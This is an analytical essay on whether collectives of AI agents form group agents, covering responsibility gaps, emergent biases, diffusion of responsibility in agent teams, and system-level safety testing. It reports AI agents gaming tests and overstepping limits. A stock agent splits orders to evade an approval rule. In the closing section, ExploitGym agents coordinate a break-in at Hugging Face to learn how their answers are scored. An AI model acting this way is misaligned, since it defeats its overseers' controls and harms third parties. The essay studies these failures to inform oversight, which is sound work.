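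Carro and Lagnado interpret their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible even when the AI had acted autonomously. The developer's rating of 82.2, the highest in that version, supports their interpretation, but that developer had neglected safety tests. In the version with a two-part AI, where the only human had made an innocent request, participants put most of the blame on software that could not compensate anyone.

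People can also blame the wrong member of a collective. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Each minute, for up to seven minutes, players decided how to divide five aircraft between the two tasks. After a bad game, they tended to attribute the failure to one of the advisers, and their changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. Parakh and Feigh infer this from how players changed their strategies, so the study is better evidence of misdirected corrections than of moral blame. A purchasing manager who replaced member B after a bad order could be making the same mistake.

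### Assets, officers and persistence

Whether a collective can pay or suffer a penalty depends on how people have set it up. Holding a firm liable works largely because the firm has assets it can lose, officers who act for it, and an identity that persists from the wrongdoing to the penalty. AI collectives rarely have all three by default.

The purchasing committee spends the manufacturer's money and has no assets of its own. Someone could set up a fund for it, but Da Silva notes that unless AI systems become legal persons, the companies that develop them will probably hold any such funds, which amounts to ordinary corporate responsibility.

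A firm's officers can appear in court, explain a decision and change the procedure that led to it. A manager could do this for the purchasing committee, much as a guardian acts for a child. An open population of agents with different owners has nobody in that position. If such a population caused harm, investigators would first have to work out which agents contributed, and *Distributional AGI Safety* expects this to be difficult. The paper therefore calls for records that let people trace and audit any consequential action.

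Persistence may be the hardest to provide. Leibo and colleagues point out that people cannot easily change their bodies or social relationships to escape a penalty, whereas an AI agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Dishonest directors do something similar when they close an indebted firm and reopen it as a "phoenix company". The manufacturer could delete the committee after a judgment and immediately start an identical one. Registering agents under a stable identity would make this harder, but the register would have to specify what it tracks. If it listed A, B and C, the manufacturer could replace all three and keep the file that caused the trouble.

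A penalty deters only if it affects later behaviour. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AIs with property would have something to lose, so people could deter them as they deter firms. This might work on the record-keeping committee. If the manager charged a fine to the committee's budget and the file recorded why, the committee's low-cost target would give it a reason to avoid the same conduct. The tallying committee discards everything after each vote, so a fine would not change its later behaviour. Someone who over-attributed agency to it might believe the fine had dealt with the problem.

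### The cost of refusing group agency

One response to the dilution argument, that only individual humans can ever be responsible, can also leave nobody accountable for a harm. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. The official inquiry found that its operator had been extremely sloppy about safety, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List explains that the law could give no weight to the sloppiness of the organisation as a whole because it required a liable individual.

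List warns against concluding too quickly that the ferry company must have been responsible. The fact that a gap in responsibility is undesirable doesn't mean there is a group to fill it. If pedestrians happen to converge in a town centre and a stampede injures several of them, nobody may have done anything wrong, and the crowd is too loosely organised to be responsible itself. The case against the company depends on whether it could have recognised that its procedures were dangerous and changed them.

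Majority voting on separate questions could commit the purchasing committee to an order that two of its members oppose. It can also leave nobody to answer for the result. *Responsibility Gaps* describes an employee-owned firm that cuts pay to fund safety measures, although all three members of its committee oppose the cut. Each member rejects a different one of the three conditions for the cut, so each condition passes two to one. An employee who complains will find that every member voted consistently.

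Better voting rules will not fully solve this. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about decisions of this kind. A procedure that never leaves a gap in responsibility and never fragments it, so that different people answer for different aspects of the outcome, must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the decision. The manufacturer could accept this and give its purchasing manager the final say on every order. The manager would then be answerable, but only if they had time to consider each order properly. A manager who approved hundreds a day unread would take the blame for decisions the committee had really made.

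Even if the purchasing committee's AI members are not recognised as a group agent, the manufacturer can still answer for failures no single employee caused, because it is itself a group agent. Accountability is harder to assign when a collective has no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court that looks only for a responsible human will not find one.

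Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself. If nobody comes forward to pay, the court can seize and sell the ship without supposing that it wanted anything. A court could likewise seize an ownerless collective's funds without first deciding whether the collective was a group agent.

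## Under-attribution and aims that no member has

A court can seize a collective's funds without deciding whether the collective is a group agent, but the purchasing manager can't always leave that question open about the committee, because the manager has to anticipate what the committee will order next. The members' own views can be a poor guide to what it will order.

### The discursive dilemma

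The committee's majorities can contradict the manufacturer's policy, as they did over reliability and need. Suppose a purchase now requires that the goods are cheap enough and that the supplier complies with safety regulations. A thinks both conditions hold, B thinks only the first does, and C thinks only the second does. If the committee votes on each condition and then applies the policy to the results, it buys the goods, although two of its three members would not.

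Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, traces it to a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified. A majority of judges can find that a defendant caused an injury, and a different majority can find that the defendant had a duty of care, while only one judge accepts both findings and so thinks the defendant is liable. A group in this position must either follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and risk reaching verdicts that most of its members reject. Pettit calls putting the group's consistency first "collectivizing reason".

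The conflict need not be rare. If each of the three members independently accepts each condition with probability q, it arises with probability

6q⁴(1 − q)²

For the committee to buy something that most members oppose, one member must accept both conditions, another only the first, and another only the second. There are six ways to assign these positions. The probability of this split is highest when q is 2/3, where it is about 13%. At that value the committee buys about 55% of what it considers, and 24% of those purchases are opposed by most members. Copies of one model will split like this less often because they tend to make the same judgments.

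In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit hold that a group's capacity for agency supervenes on its members' contributions, which means that it could not differ unless something about those contributions differed too. A rational group's judgment on a question still can't generally be inferred from its members' judgments on that question alone. But if the manager knew the voting rule and every member's view on each condition, they could work out the result.

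For this reason, a single verdict that most members reject is weak evidence of a group agent. The tallying committee, which discards everything after each order, could use the same voting rule and make the same purchase, and so could a spreadsheet.

### Earlier verdicts that bind later ones

Pettit's case for group minds depends on how a group's judgments accumulate over time. A group with a purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and sooner or later its past judgments imply an answer to a new question before anyone has voted on it. If the members vote anyway, the result may contradict those judgments, and a group that often contradicts itself will pursue its purpose badly and lose the respect of outsiders. Groups with a purpose are therefore under strong pressure to let past judgments guide new ones.

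Pettit illustrates this with a political party. In March a majority of its members vote against raising taxes, and in June a majority vote to spend more on defence. In September the party has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending, another wants to cut defence and spend more elsewhere, and another would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's views are consistent, but if they decide September's question by majority vote, the party will promise to spend more on everything without raising taxes to pay for it.

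The record-keeping committee can face the same problem. Suppose that in March it finds a supplier compliant, with A and C in favour, and records the finding in its file. The manager then replaces all three members with agents that would each have found the supplier non-compliant. In June the new members agree that an offer from this supplier is cheap enough, and the committee places the order because its earlier findings bind its later decisions. No current member believes that the supplier is compliant, so a manager who had asked them about it would have expected no purchase.

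Pettit calls a group that reasons in this way an integrated collectivity, as opposed to an aggregate, and argues that it is an intentional subject, meaning a real holder of beliefs and intentions. Pettit attributes the opposing view to the philosopher Anthony Quinton, for whom saying that a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. The employee-owned firm is a hard case for Quinton because, in Pettit's version, it gives up a pay rise against the wishes of every member. Pettit concedes that such groups are unusual subjects. They have no perception or memory of their own, their judgments are yes or no rather than degrees of confidence, and they have views only on matters related to their purpose. The record-keeping committee may have a memory that Pettit's human groups lack, since its file works as one.

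Moen's objection about insincere voting applies here too. Pettit considers another objection, that a system which looks like an agent isn't one if somebody operates it by remote control or has rigged its responses in advance. Human members impose consistency on themselves, whereas the committee's software imposes it on A, B and C. This difference seems harmless as long as the software only keeps the committee consistent with its own findings and doesn't determine those findings.

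However, the dilemma concerns what a group accepts, which is different from what it aims to do. The March finding explains why the committee treats the supplier as compliant, but not why it is trying to keep eight weeks of stock, a goal that came from the manufacturer. Three studies from 2026 are more relevant to whether AI collectives can develop aims of their own, because they compare what groups of language-model agents do with what one agent does alone.

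### Group size and the naming game

A population can settle on something its members disfavour even without a voting rule. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five encounters. They never learn that they belong to a population, and they get no reward for agreement across it. Nearly all the populations still converged on one word.

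Running very large populations of language models would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models. The study covered eleven word pairs and four models released in 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B.

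Flint and colleagues compared the word an agent tended to choose at the start, with an empty memory, with the word on which the population converged. Sometimes interaction strengthened an existing preference. In other cases it created one. GPT-4o agents were roughly neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Number of agents | Populations settling on "African" |
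|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay". The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White"). Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and GPT and Llama populations on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference.

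A simplified example shows how neutral agents can produce a biased population. An agent might pick X and Y equally often when it has no memory, but pick X 60% of the time after a mismatch, when it remembers one of each. Asking the agent for its first choice would reveal no bias. But early mismatches are common in a population, so X becomes the more frequent choice, and agents that have seen more Xs then choose X more often. A few chance encounters can still lead a small population to settle on Y, but in a large population their effects average out.

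The result is therefore a good reason to doubt what a member's first choice reveals, but it gives little support to the idea of a group mind. The simulation contains a list of probabilities for individual agents and a rule for pairing them, and it predicts what the population will do without assigning the population a goal. In the university's account of the study, by Quadir, senior author Andrea Baronchelli compares the effect to a traffic jam, which nobody could understand by studying one car. The comparison also fits because a traffic jam has no goals.

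Flint and colleagues define "misalignment" as a mismatch between agents' preferences and the population's choice, whether or not it harms anyone. When agents could add brief reasons for their choices, populations still developed biases that grew with the number of agents, but Flint and colleagues have not yet fully tested whether reversals occur in that setting.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Unlike agents in a naming game, the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* had a common task. The paper compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one experiment, each used 400 patient records to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then tested the programs on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging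 one cost $500.

The instructions called for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and spent at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients. Even a program that made no mistakes would have had to miss half the cases to stay within budget. The experiment therefore measured which target the agents sacrificed.

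Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's performance in one kind of team was therefore a poor predictor of its performance in another.

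The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. The coders tended to finish their own modules without running the whole program on patient data. When agents noticed that the program was missing sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to a colleague.

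To measure this, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they account for 84% of the original gap. That figure is probably too high, because the labelling model had each run's final result in advance, which may have biased its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

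Diffusion of responsibility explains the missed patients without any aim to put money before patients, though somebody who saw only the finished programs might infer one. The results of reorganising the teams support this explanation. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, raised the average score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the improvement to 32 points. Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably close the gap. A team that aimed to save money might have worked around the new safety lead. This evidence is only suggestive, because the lead helped less with some models and the researchers weren't testing for a hidden aim.

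### Separate agents and shared resources

The coders worked for the same client, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent had a different user. The users had no common goal but depended on the same limited resource. Across 77 scenarios, *Worse Together* compared a single coordinator serving all the users with teams of agents that could message one another.

The scenarios had four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, developers queuing to merge code before a release, urgent patients seeking appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of people ordering food or booking travel together. The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three. For computing and code, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and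 the patient who lost a slot got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code merges | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

Many agents in the computing teams never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the teams grew from four members to sixteen. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. In the code queue, the coordinator was much more consistent than the teams at merging the most valuable changes first.

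In the food and travel setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When failed Opus 5 cases were rerun with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Without the rule, 45.5% of reruns succeeded, so the rule itself added about 28 percentage points.

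A coordinator differs from a team in more than the number of agents, because it also sees everyone's requests in one place. But missing information can't be the whole explanation. In the clinic scenarios where facts arrived over several calls, for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed, at least one agent eventually had all the facts. The Opus 5 team's success rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending a call.

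These results count against a collective aim. A group whose members stay idle, leave messages unread and undo one another's choices is failing to act as one agent. The coordinator is the better candidate for agency, but it is already a single agent.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that a group can do badly just because its members think alike. Nine agents chose between a resource that could handle six jobs and another that could handle two, so a group could complete eight jobs only by dividing its requests. Each agent's instructions included a number. When a group's agents all saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the larger resource and completed six jobs, and the other seven groups completed even fewer. When the agents saw different numbers, nine groups completed all eight jobs. The total number of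 requests for the larger resource was nearly the same in both arrangements, 158 and 160 out of 216, but the requests were distributed differently among the groups.

### What would show a collective aim

All these outcomes are emergent, meaning that nobody would have expected them from studying one member alone. A collective aim is more than an emergent outcome. It is a goal that explains the group's joint behaviour, including how that behaviour changes when circumstances do, even if no member has that goal.

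A group with an aim should find a new way to its goal when the old one stops working. Keeping its course when somebody disturbs it or replaces its members is weaker evidence of an aim, because a traffic jam can do this to some extent. A jam can last for hours while every car in it leaves and others arrive, and if the police clear it, it may form again at the same bottleneck. But opening another lane ends the jam, which has no mechanism for blocking the road in another way.

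The manager could apply this to the record-keeping committee by forbidding orders from its usual supplier. If the committee finds another supplier, or places smaller orders with several, and stock returns to eight weeks, the target explains its behaviour better than a habit of ordering from one firm does. Replacing the members is also informative if the new ones run on different models. Copies of the old members would have the same tendencies, so the test would show little about the group if its behaviour continued.

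The manager would also have to check what the members want individually. If A, B and C each have instructions to maintain eight weeks of stock, they may restore that level just by following their instructions. The same problem affected Riedl's guessing game, in which every agent knew the group's goal. A stronger test would give each member a narrow job, such as judging prices or compliance, and leave the target only in the shared file and the committee's procedures. If the committee still returned to eight weeks of stock after a disruption, the aim would belong to the committee in a way it didn't belong to any member.

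None of the three studies ran such a test. Flint and colleagues calculated what happens when something slightly disturbs a very large population that has settled on a word. In many cases the population returns to that word, but this alone doesn't show that it has a goal, since a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl. The researchers did not check whether the population could reach the word by another route. *Aligning AI Teams* changed the members' roles before the work began, and Paliskara and colleagues changed instructions and permissions. These changes help identify why teams fail, but they don't show whether a team would defend a goal against interference.

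*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) comes closer. It measures how far collective welfare fell, and how quickly it recovered, when groups of people and groups of language-model agents were disrupted. Human groups were consistently more resilient, and communication appeared to be crucial for recovery among the language models. But the researchers chose collective welfare as the measure, and a group's welfare can recover because each member is looking after its own welfare. The causal test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose could help determine whether that explains the recovery, but they have not yet applied it to groups of language models.

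Whether such groups have collective aims therefore remains largely untested, and it would be a mistake to treat these studies as evidence for or against such aims.

### What a denier of group agency would miss

A manager who is convinced that the record-keeping committee is just A, B and C could predict its orders well as long as nothing changes, but could go wrong when intervening. If the manager replaced all three members to end a bias against a region's suppliers, they would expect the bias to disappear, but the findings in the file would preserve it. After banning one costly practice, the manager would not expect the committee to reach the same target by another. If the manager looked for the member behind the unwanted aim, they would find nobody and might be reassured.

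A more careful denier could avoid these mistakes by treating the file, the target and the voting rule as part of the members' circumstances. This may be enough in principle, because the group's behaviour depends on what its members do with those things, but the description soon becomes unmanageable. The simulated agents in the naming game had 1,365 possible histories because they remembered five encounters. With ten encounters there would be about 1.4 million, and agents that exchange ordinary sentences have far more. The manager can instead use and test a single claim, that the committee is trying to keep eight weeks of stock.

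An observer who denies group agency can still see the failures in the three studies. Someone who thinks of a team as nine separate programs can run all nine together, notice that none tested the finished product, and appoint a safety lead. They can also vary the size of a population or make agents read their messages before checkout. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, warn of dangerous populations of agents without supposing that the populations have minds. In their example, a hundred fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with a catch, which gives the others a reason to ignore the next warning. A regulator could foresee this from the captains' incentives alone.

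A denier may even have an advantage when members vote insincerely, as Moen describes, because the denier is already looking at their motives.

This affects which harms the manager should count as costs of under-attribution. The persistent bias in the file counts towards U if recognising the committee as an agent would have led the manager to check the file. The harm to patients whom the sepsis teams missed does not, because an observer who correctly regarded those teams as aggregates could have found the problem by testing the finished program.

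## Under-attribution and testing the parts one at a time

An assessor who tested each of the sepsis coders separately would have missed their team's failure. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Component assessment means testing each member separately and inferring that the whole is safe, while system-level assessment means testing the members together in the setting where they will act.

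Testing A, B and C separately doesn't fully test the purchasing committee they form, even if the committee really is just an aggregate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Someone who under-attributes agency can easily miss this, because if the committee is nothing more than A, B and C, testing each of them seems to cover everything.

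### Where the inference fails

Several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. Suppose agent A explains a delay to a supplier by saying that somebody in the purchasing office is on sick leave. A week later, agent B asks the same supplier to send invoices to Maria Keller's deputy until May. Neither message reveals who is ill, so each would pass a privacy test, but the supplier can work it out by combining them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that agents may combine leaked information in ways that no single assessment would anticipate. People can also divide a harmful task on purpose, so that no single model sees enough of it to refuse.

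Other failures arise from interactions that the test left out. In an example from the 2026 report, a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent a coffee order with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent follows its own company's conventions, so each would pass a test that its company had written.

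A member may also behave differently once others respond to it. The 2025 report describes a hypothetical retailer with one agent that keeps goods in stock and another that limits the cash spent on unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything as critical, and the cash agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000. The stock agent responds by splitting its large orders into purchases of $9,999. Testing the stock agent alone would probably not have revealed this, because there would have been no approval rule to get around.

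Shared faults cause a different problem. The same report describes five fraud-detection agents built on one base model, all of which miss a new kind of fraud because the model misreads a particular language pattern. If each agent misses 10% of frauds, all five will miss one fraud in 100,000 when their errors are independent and one in ten when their errors always coincide. Each agent's miss rate is 10% in both situations, so the assessor has to compare the agents' answers to the same cases.

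These examples are invented, but the 2026 report also describes a real one. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A component test might have caught o3's tendency to make things up, but it would not have shown that an empty file could prolong the mistake for days, or that using models from different companies would fail to stop it.

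Hammond and colleagues describe more systematically what single-agent tests miss, because their account excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. They divide the remaining failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. Collusion is particularly easy to miss. A pricing agent that avoids pointless price wars may look sensible when tested alone, and customers are harmed only when its competitors do the same.

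### The number of combinations

As a collective grows, an assessor soon has too many interactions to check one by one. A collective of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and some failures occur only among three or more members.

| Members | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

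These figures overstate the testing needed in some ways. If nine specialists communicate only with an orchestrator, the team has nine direct links instead of 45, although a shared file can still connect members that never exchange messages. Running all ten members together also tests many pairs at once. But a successful run doesn't rule out failures under other conditions. For example, two members may clash only when a supplier is late and the budget is nearly spent, and the assessor may never create that situation.

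### What the Gradient Institute recommends

Both reports by Reid and colleagues come from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, and had support from the Australian government's industry department. The 2025 report covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. It recommends testing in stages, first in simplified simulations, then in a realistic but isolated environment, then in a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally in full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage conflict with those of an earlier one, the assessor should find out why before going further.

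Assessors should set up the members exactly as they will be in use, since a reworded prompt or a new tool can change how they behave together. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing the group with a single agent doing the same work, and deliberately disrupting the group. For the purchasing committee, an assessor could simulate several months of orders, then replace B with a faulty agent or hide a price rise from C.

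The 2026 report extends this to agents that belong to different organisations. It suggests introducing faults where one agent hands work to another, such as a corrupted message or a late reply, and measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. A company that cannot inspect its suppliers' agents cannot do this alone, so Reid and colleagues propose joint tests in a shared environment. If it cannot arrange these, it can build a range of plausible supplier agents and test against them, but the results will depend on its guesses about how the real ones work. The report presents these methods as options because the right precautions depend on how much harm a failure could do.

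The evidence for these recommendations is uneven. The two reports share an institute and most of their authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The 2025 report acknowledges that there is little data on real failures, and the 2026 report still calls it scarce, partly because companies have reputational reasons to keep failures private. The 2026 report cites a position paper for the claim that safe agents may form an unsafe system, but one example is enough to support that claim, and the coffee order is one. Neither report estimates how often collectives fail after their components pass assessment.

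How much component assessment misleads probably varies a great deal with the system's design. When the institute consulted companies in mid-2026, it found that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Some systems passed a query, with its full context, from one agent to another, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Component assessment should mislead much less in these systems than in a team whose members negotiate for weeks.

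Testing the parts is still worthwhile. The 2026 report describes a study by Barrak of a chain of three agents, in which the first planned a task, the second carried it out and the third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. An assessor of such a chain should test the planner thoroughly on its own and not count on the critic to catch the planner's mistakes.

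### Which agents belong in the test

An assessor has to decide what "the whole" includes before testing it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends out some small open-source agents, and works with the user's home assistant and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Nobody can easily tell which AI was responsible, or whether the original agent and its seventeen copies count as one agent or eighteen.

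Arbel and colleagues argue that the number of agents we count should depend on their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna is blamed whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as separate agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Treating them as two would be under-attribution and would make evasion easy.

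The same mistake can spoil a safety test. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all copies of a model shared one set of goals, ending a single conversation would not be a shutdown worth resisting, because the other copies could keep pursuing those goals. An assessor who ended one conversation and met no resistance would therefore learn little about whether the model would resist being withdrawn altogether. Similarly, the record-keeping committee might not resist the removal of A, B and C, since its file and target would survive.

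However, shared goals are a poor guide to what else the test should include. The supplier's agent in the coffee example does not share the buyer's goals or form a group agent with the buyer, but a test that left it out would miss the error. For safety purposes, the assessor should first include whatever substantially affects what the members do, then ask which of those things form an agent. This boundary is also hard to draw because, as Reid and colleagues note in the 2026 report, the members and the links between them may change during use, and the members adapt to one another.

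The law might reduce the difficulty by creating a boundary, where assessors would otherwise have to find one. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because any others might waste the corporation's resources. If they are right, each corporation would gradually start to behave like one agent. But no such corporations exist yet, and an assessor would still have to test how one corporation's AIs interact with another's.

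### The costs of testing wholes

A system-level test of the purchasing committee needs all three members, the file, the ordering software and some simulated suppliers. It has to run for a long time because some failures develop only after many rounds. The assessor also has to repeat the test, since the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as failures get rarer. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs give reasonable confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each run simulates a month of purchasing and costs €20, 300 runs cost €6,000 and 3,000 cost €60,000. A change to A's instructions could mean starting again, whereas component assessment would require retesting only A.

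Even then, the simulation may differ from real use. The 2025 report suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, so that with a factor of 3 an observed rate of 2% becomes 6%. This does not work if the assessor has seen no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. After 300 clean runs, a more cautious assessor would start from the 1% failure rate that the runs could not rule out, and plan for 3%. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately provoking rare failures instead of repeating ordinary runs.

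A long run produces far more messages than a person can check, so assessors often give them to another language model to review, which may share the members' blind spots. The 2025 report advises checking a sample of the model's judgments against those of human readers.

These costs are substantial, but most are not reasons against attributing agency. The manager has good reason to test the committee as a whole even if it is an aggregate, so O, the cost of over-attribution, should include only the cost of the additional tests that assume a group agent.

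### Whether the assessor needs the idea of a group agent

This suggests an objection to blaming any of these failures on under-attribution. An assessor can find the coffee error by connecting the two agents, the privacy leak by reading all the messages together, and the shared blind spot by comparing answers, all without calling the group an agent. On this view, the assessor's mistake was to test too little, and any competent engineer could correct it.

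For most of the harms described so far, the objection is right. Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that can lead to multi-agent failures, and only one, emergent agency, concerns goals or capabilities that arise from combining harmless systems. The others include private information and feedback loops, which can cause failures even in a plain aggregate. Reid and colleagues recommend system-level testing in the 2026 report, but state that words such as "planning" imply no human-like understanding or intent. They also list "emergent collective agency" as a possible failure in open populations. They cite Riedl's guessing game as evidence, but the results were too mixed to support much confidence.

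The objection is less convincing when the assessor can't test everything and has to choose what to test. A hypothesis about the group's goal can help with that choice, especially when the manager introduces a new safeguard. A goal-directed system tends to try another approach when one is blocked, as Arbel and colleagues also note, so the assessor can use the hypothesis to predict roughly where a workaround will lead.

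Suppose the record-keeping committee usually places one €30,000 order a month to keep eight weeks of stock, and the manager introduces a rule that any order above €10,000 needs human approval. An assessor who treats the committee as three separate voters might check that no large order goes through without approval, and report that the rule works. But if the committee is pursuing its eight-week target, it may switch to four orders of €7,500. The assessor should therefore watch total spending and stock levels as well as the size of each order.

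Aggregates also adapt to safeguards. When a city closes a road, drivers fill the side streets, and a planner can predict this from each driver's destination. The retailer's stock agent split its orders because of its own goal, which an assessor could have found in its instructions. In both cases, the goals of individual members are enough to predict the workaround. The idea of a group agent helps when those goals are not enough, as when each member has a narrow job and the stock target appears only in the shared file.

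A defender of the objection could reply, correctly, that good engineers look for workarounds anyway. But the committee could respond to the new rule in more ways than an assessor could test, and the hypothesis that it wants eight weeks of stock helps the assessor choose the few to test first. If the hypothesis is wrong, the assessor will waste some time testing workarounds that the committee would never attempt.

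If the committee does start splitting its orders, the manager can again change the target in the file to test whether the target is the cause. Suppose the manager lowers it until a single order of €9,000 a month is enough. If the committee still places four orders of €7,500, the cause is more likely to be a habit or a member's own instructions.

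## One incident described as a collective agent and as a company's failure

The purchasing committee is invented, but in July 2026 a far larger AI collective did real harm. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. Some made contact anyway, organised themselves, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who agreed on most of the facts described the incident in very different ways.

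### What the agents did

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

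Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its tasks. The agents therefore looked for another way to get a passing score, preferably one that would work for all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their answers.

The agents divided up the work. When one early organiser was running out of its computing budget, it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more budget left. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work passed down this chain.

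The agents also had rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto a step. In one case, an agent wanted to restore a shared file whose owner had stopped responding. It considered what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, heard nothing, and proceeded.

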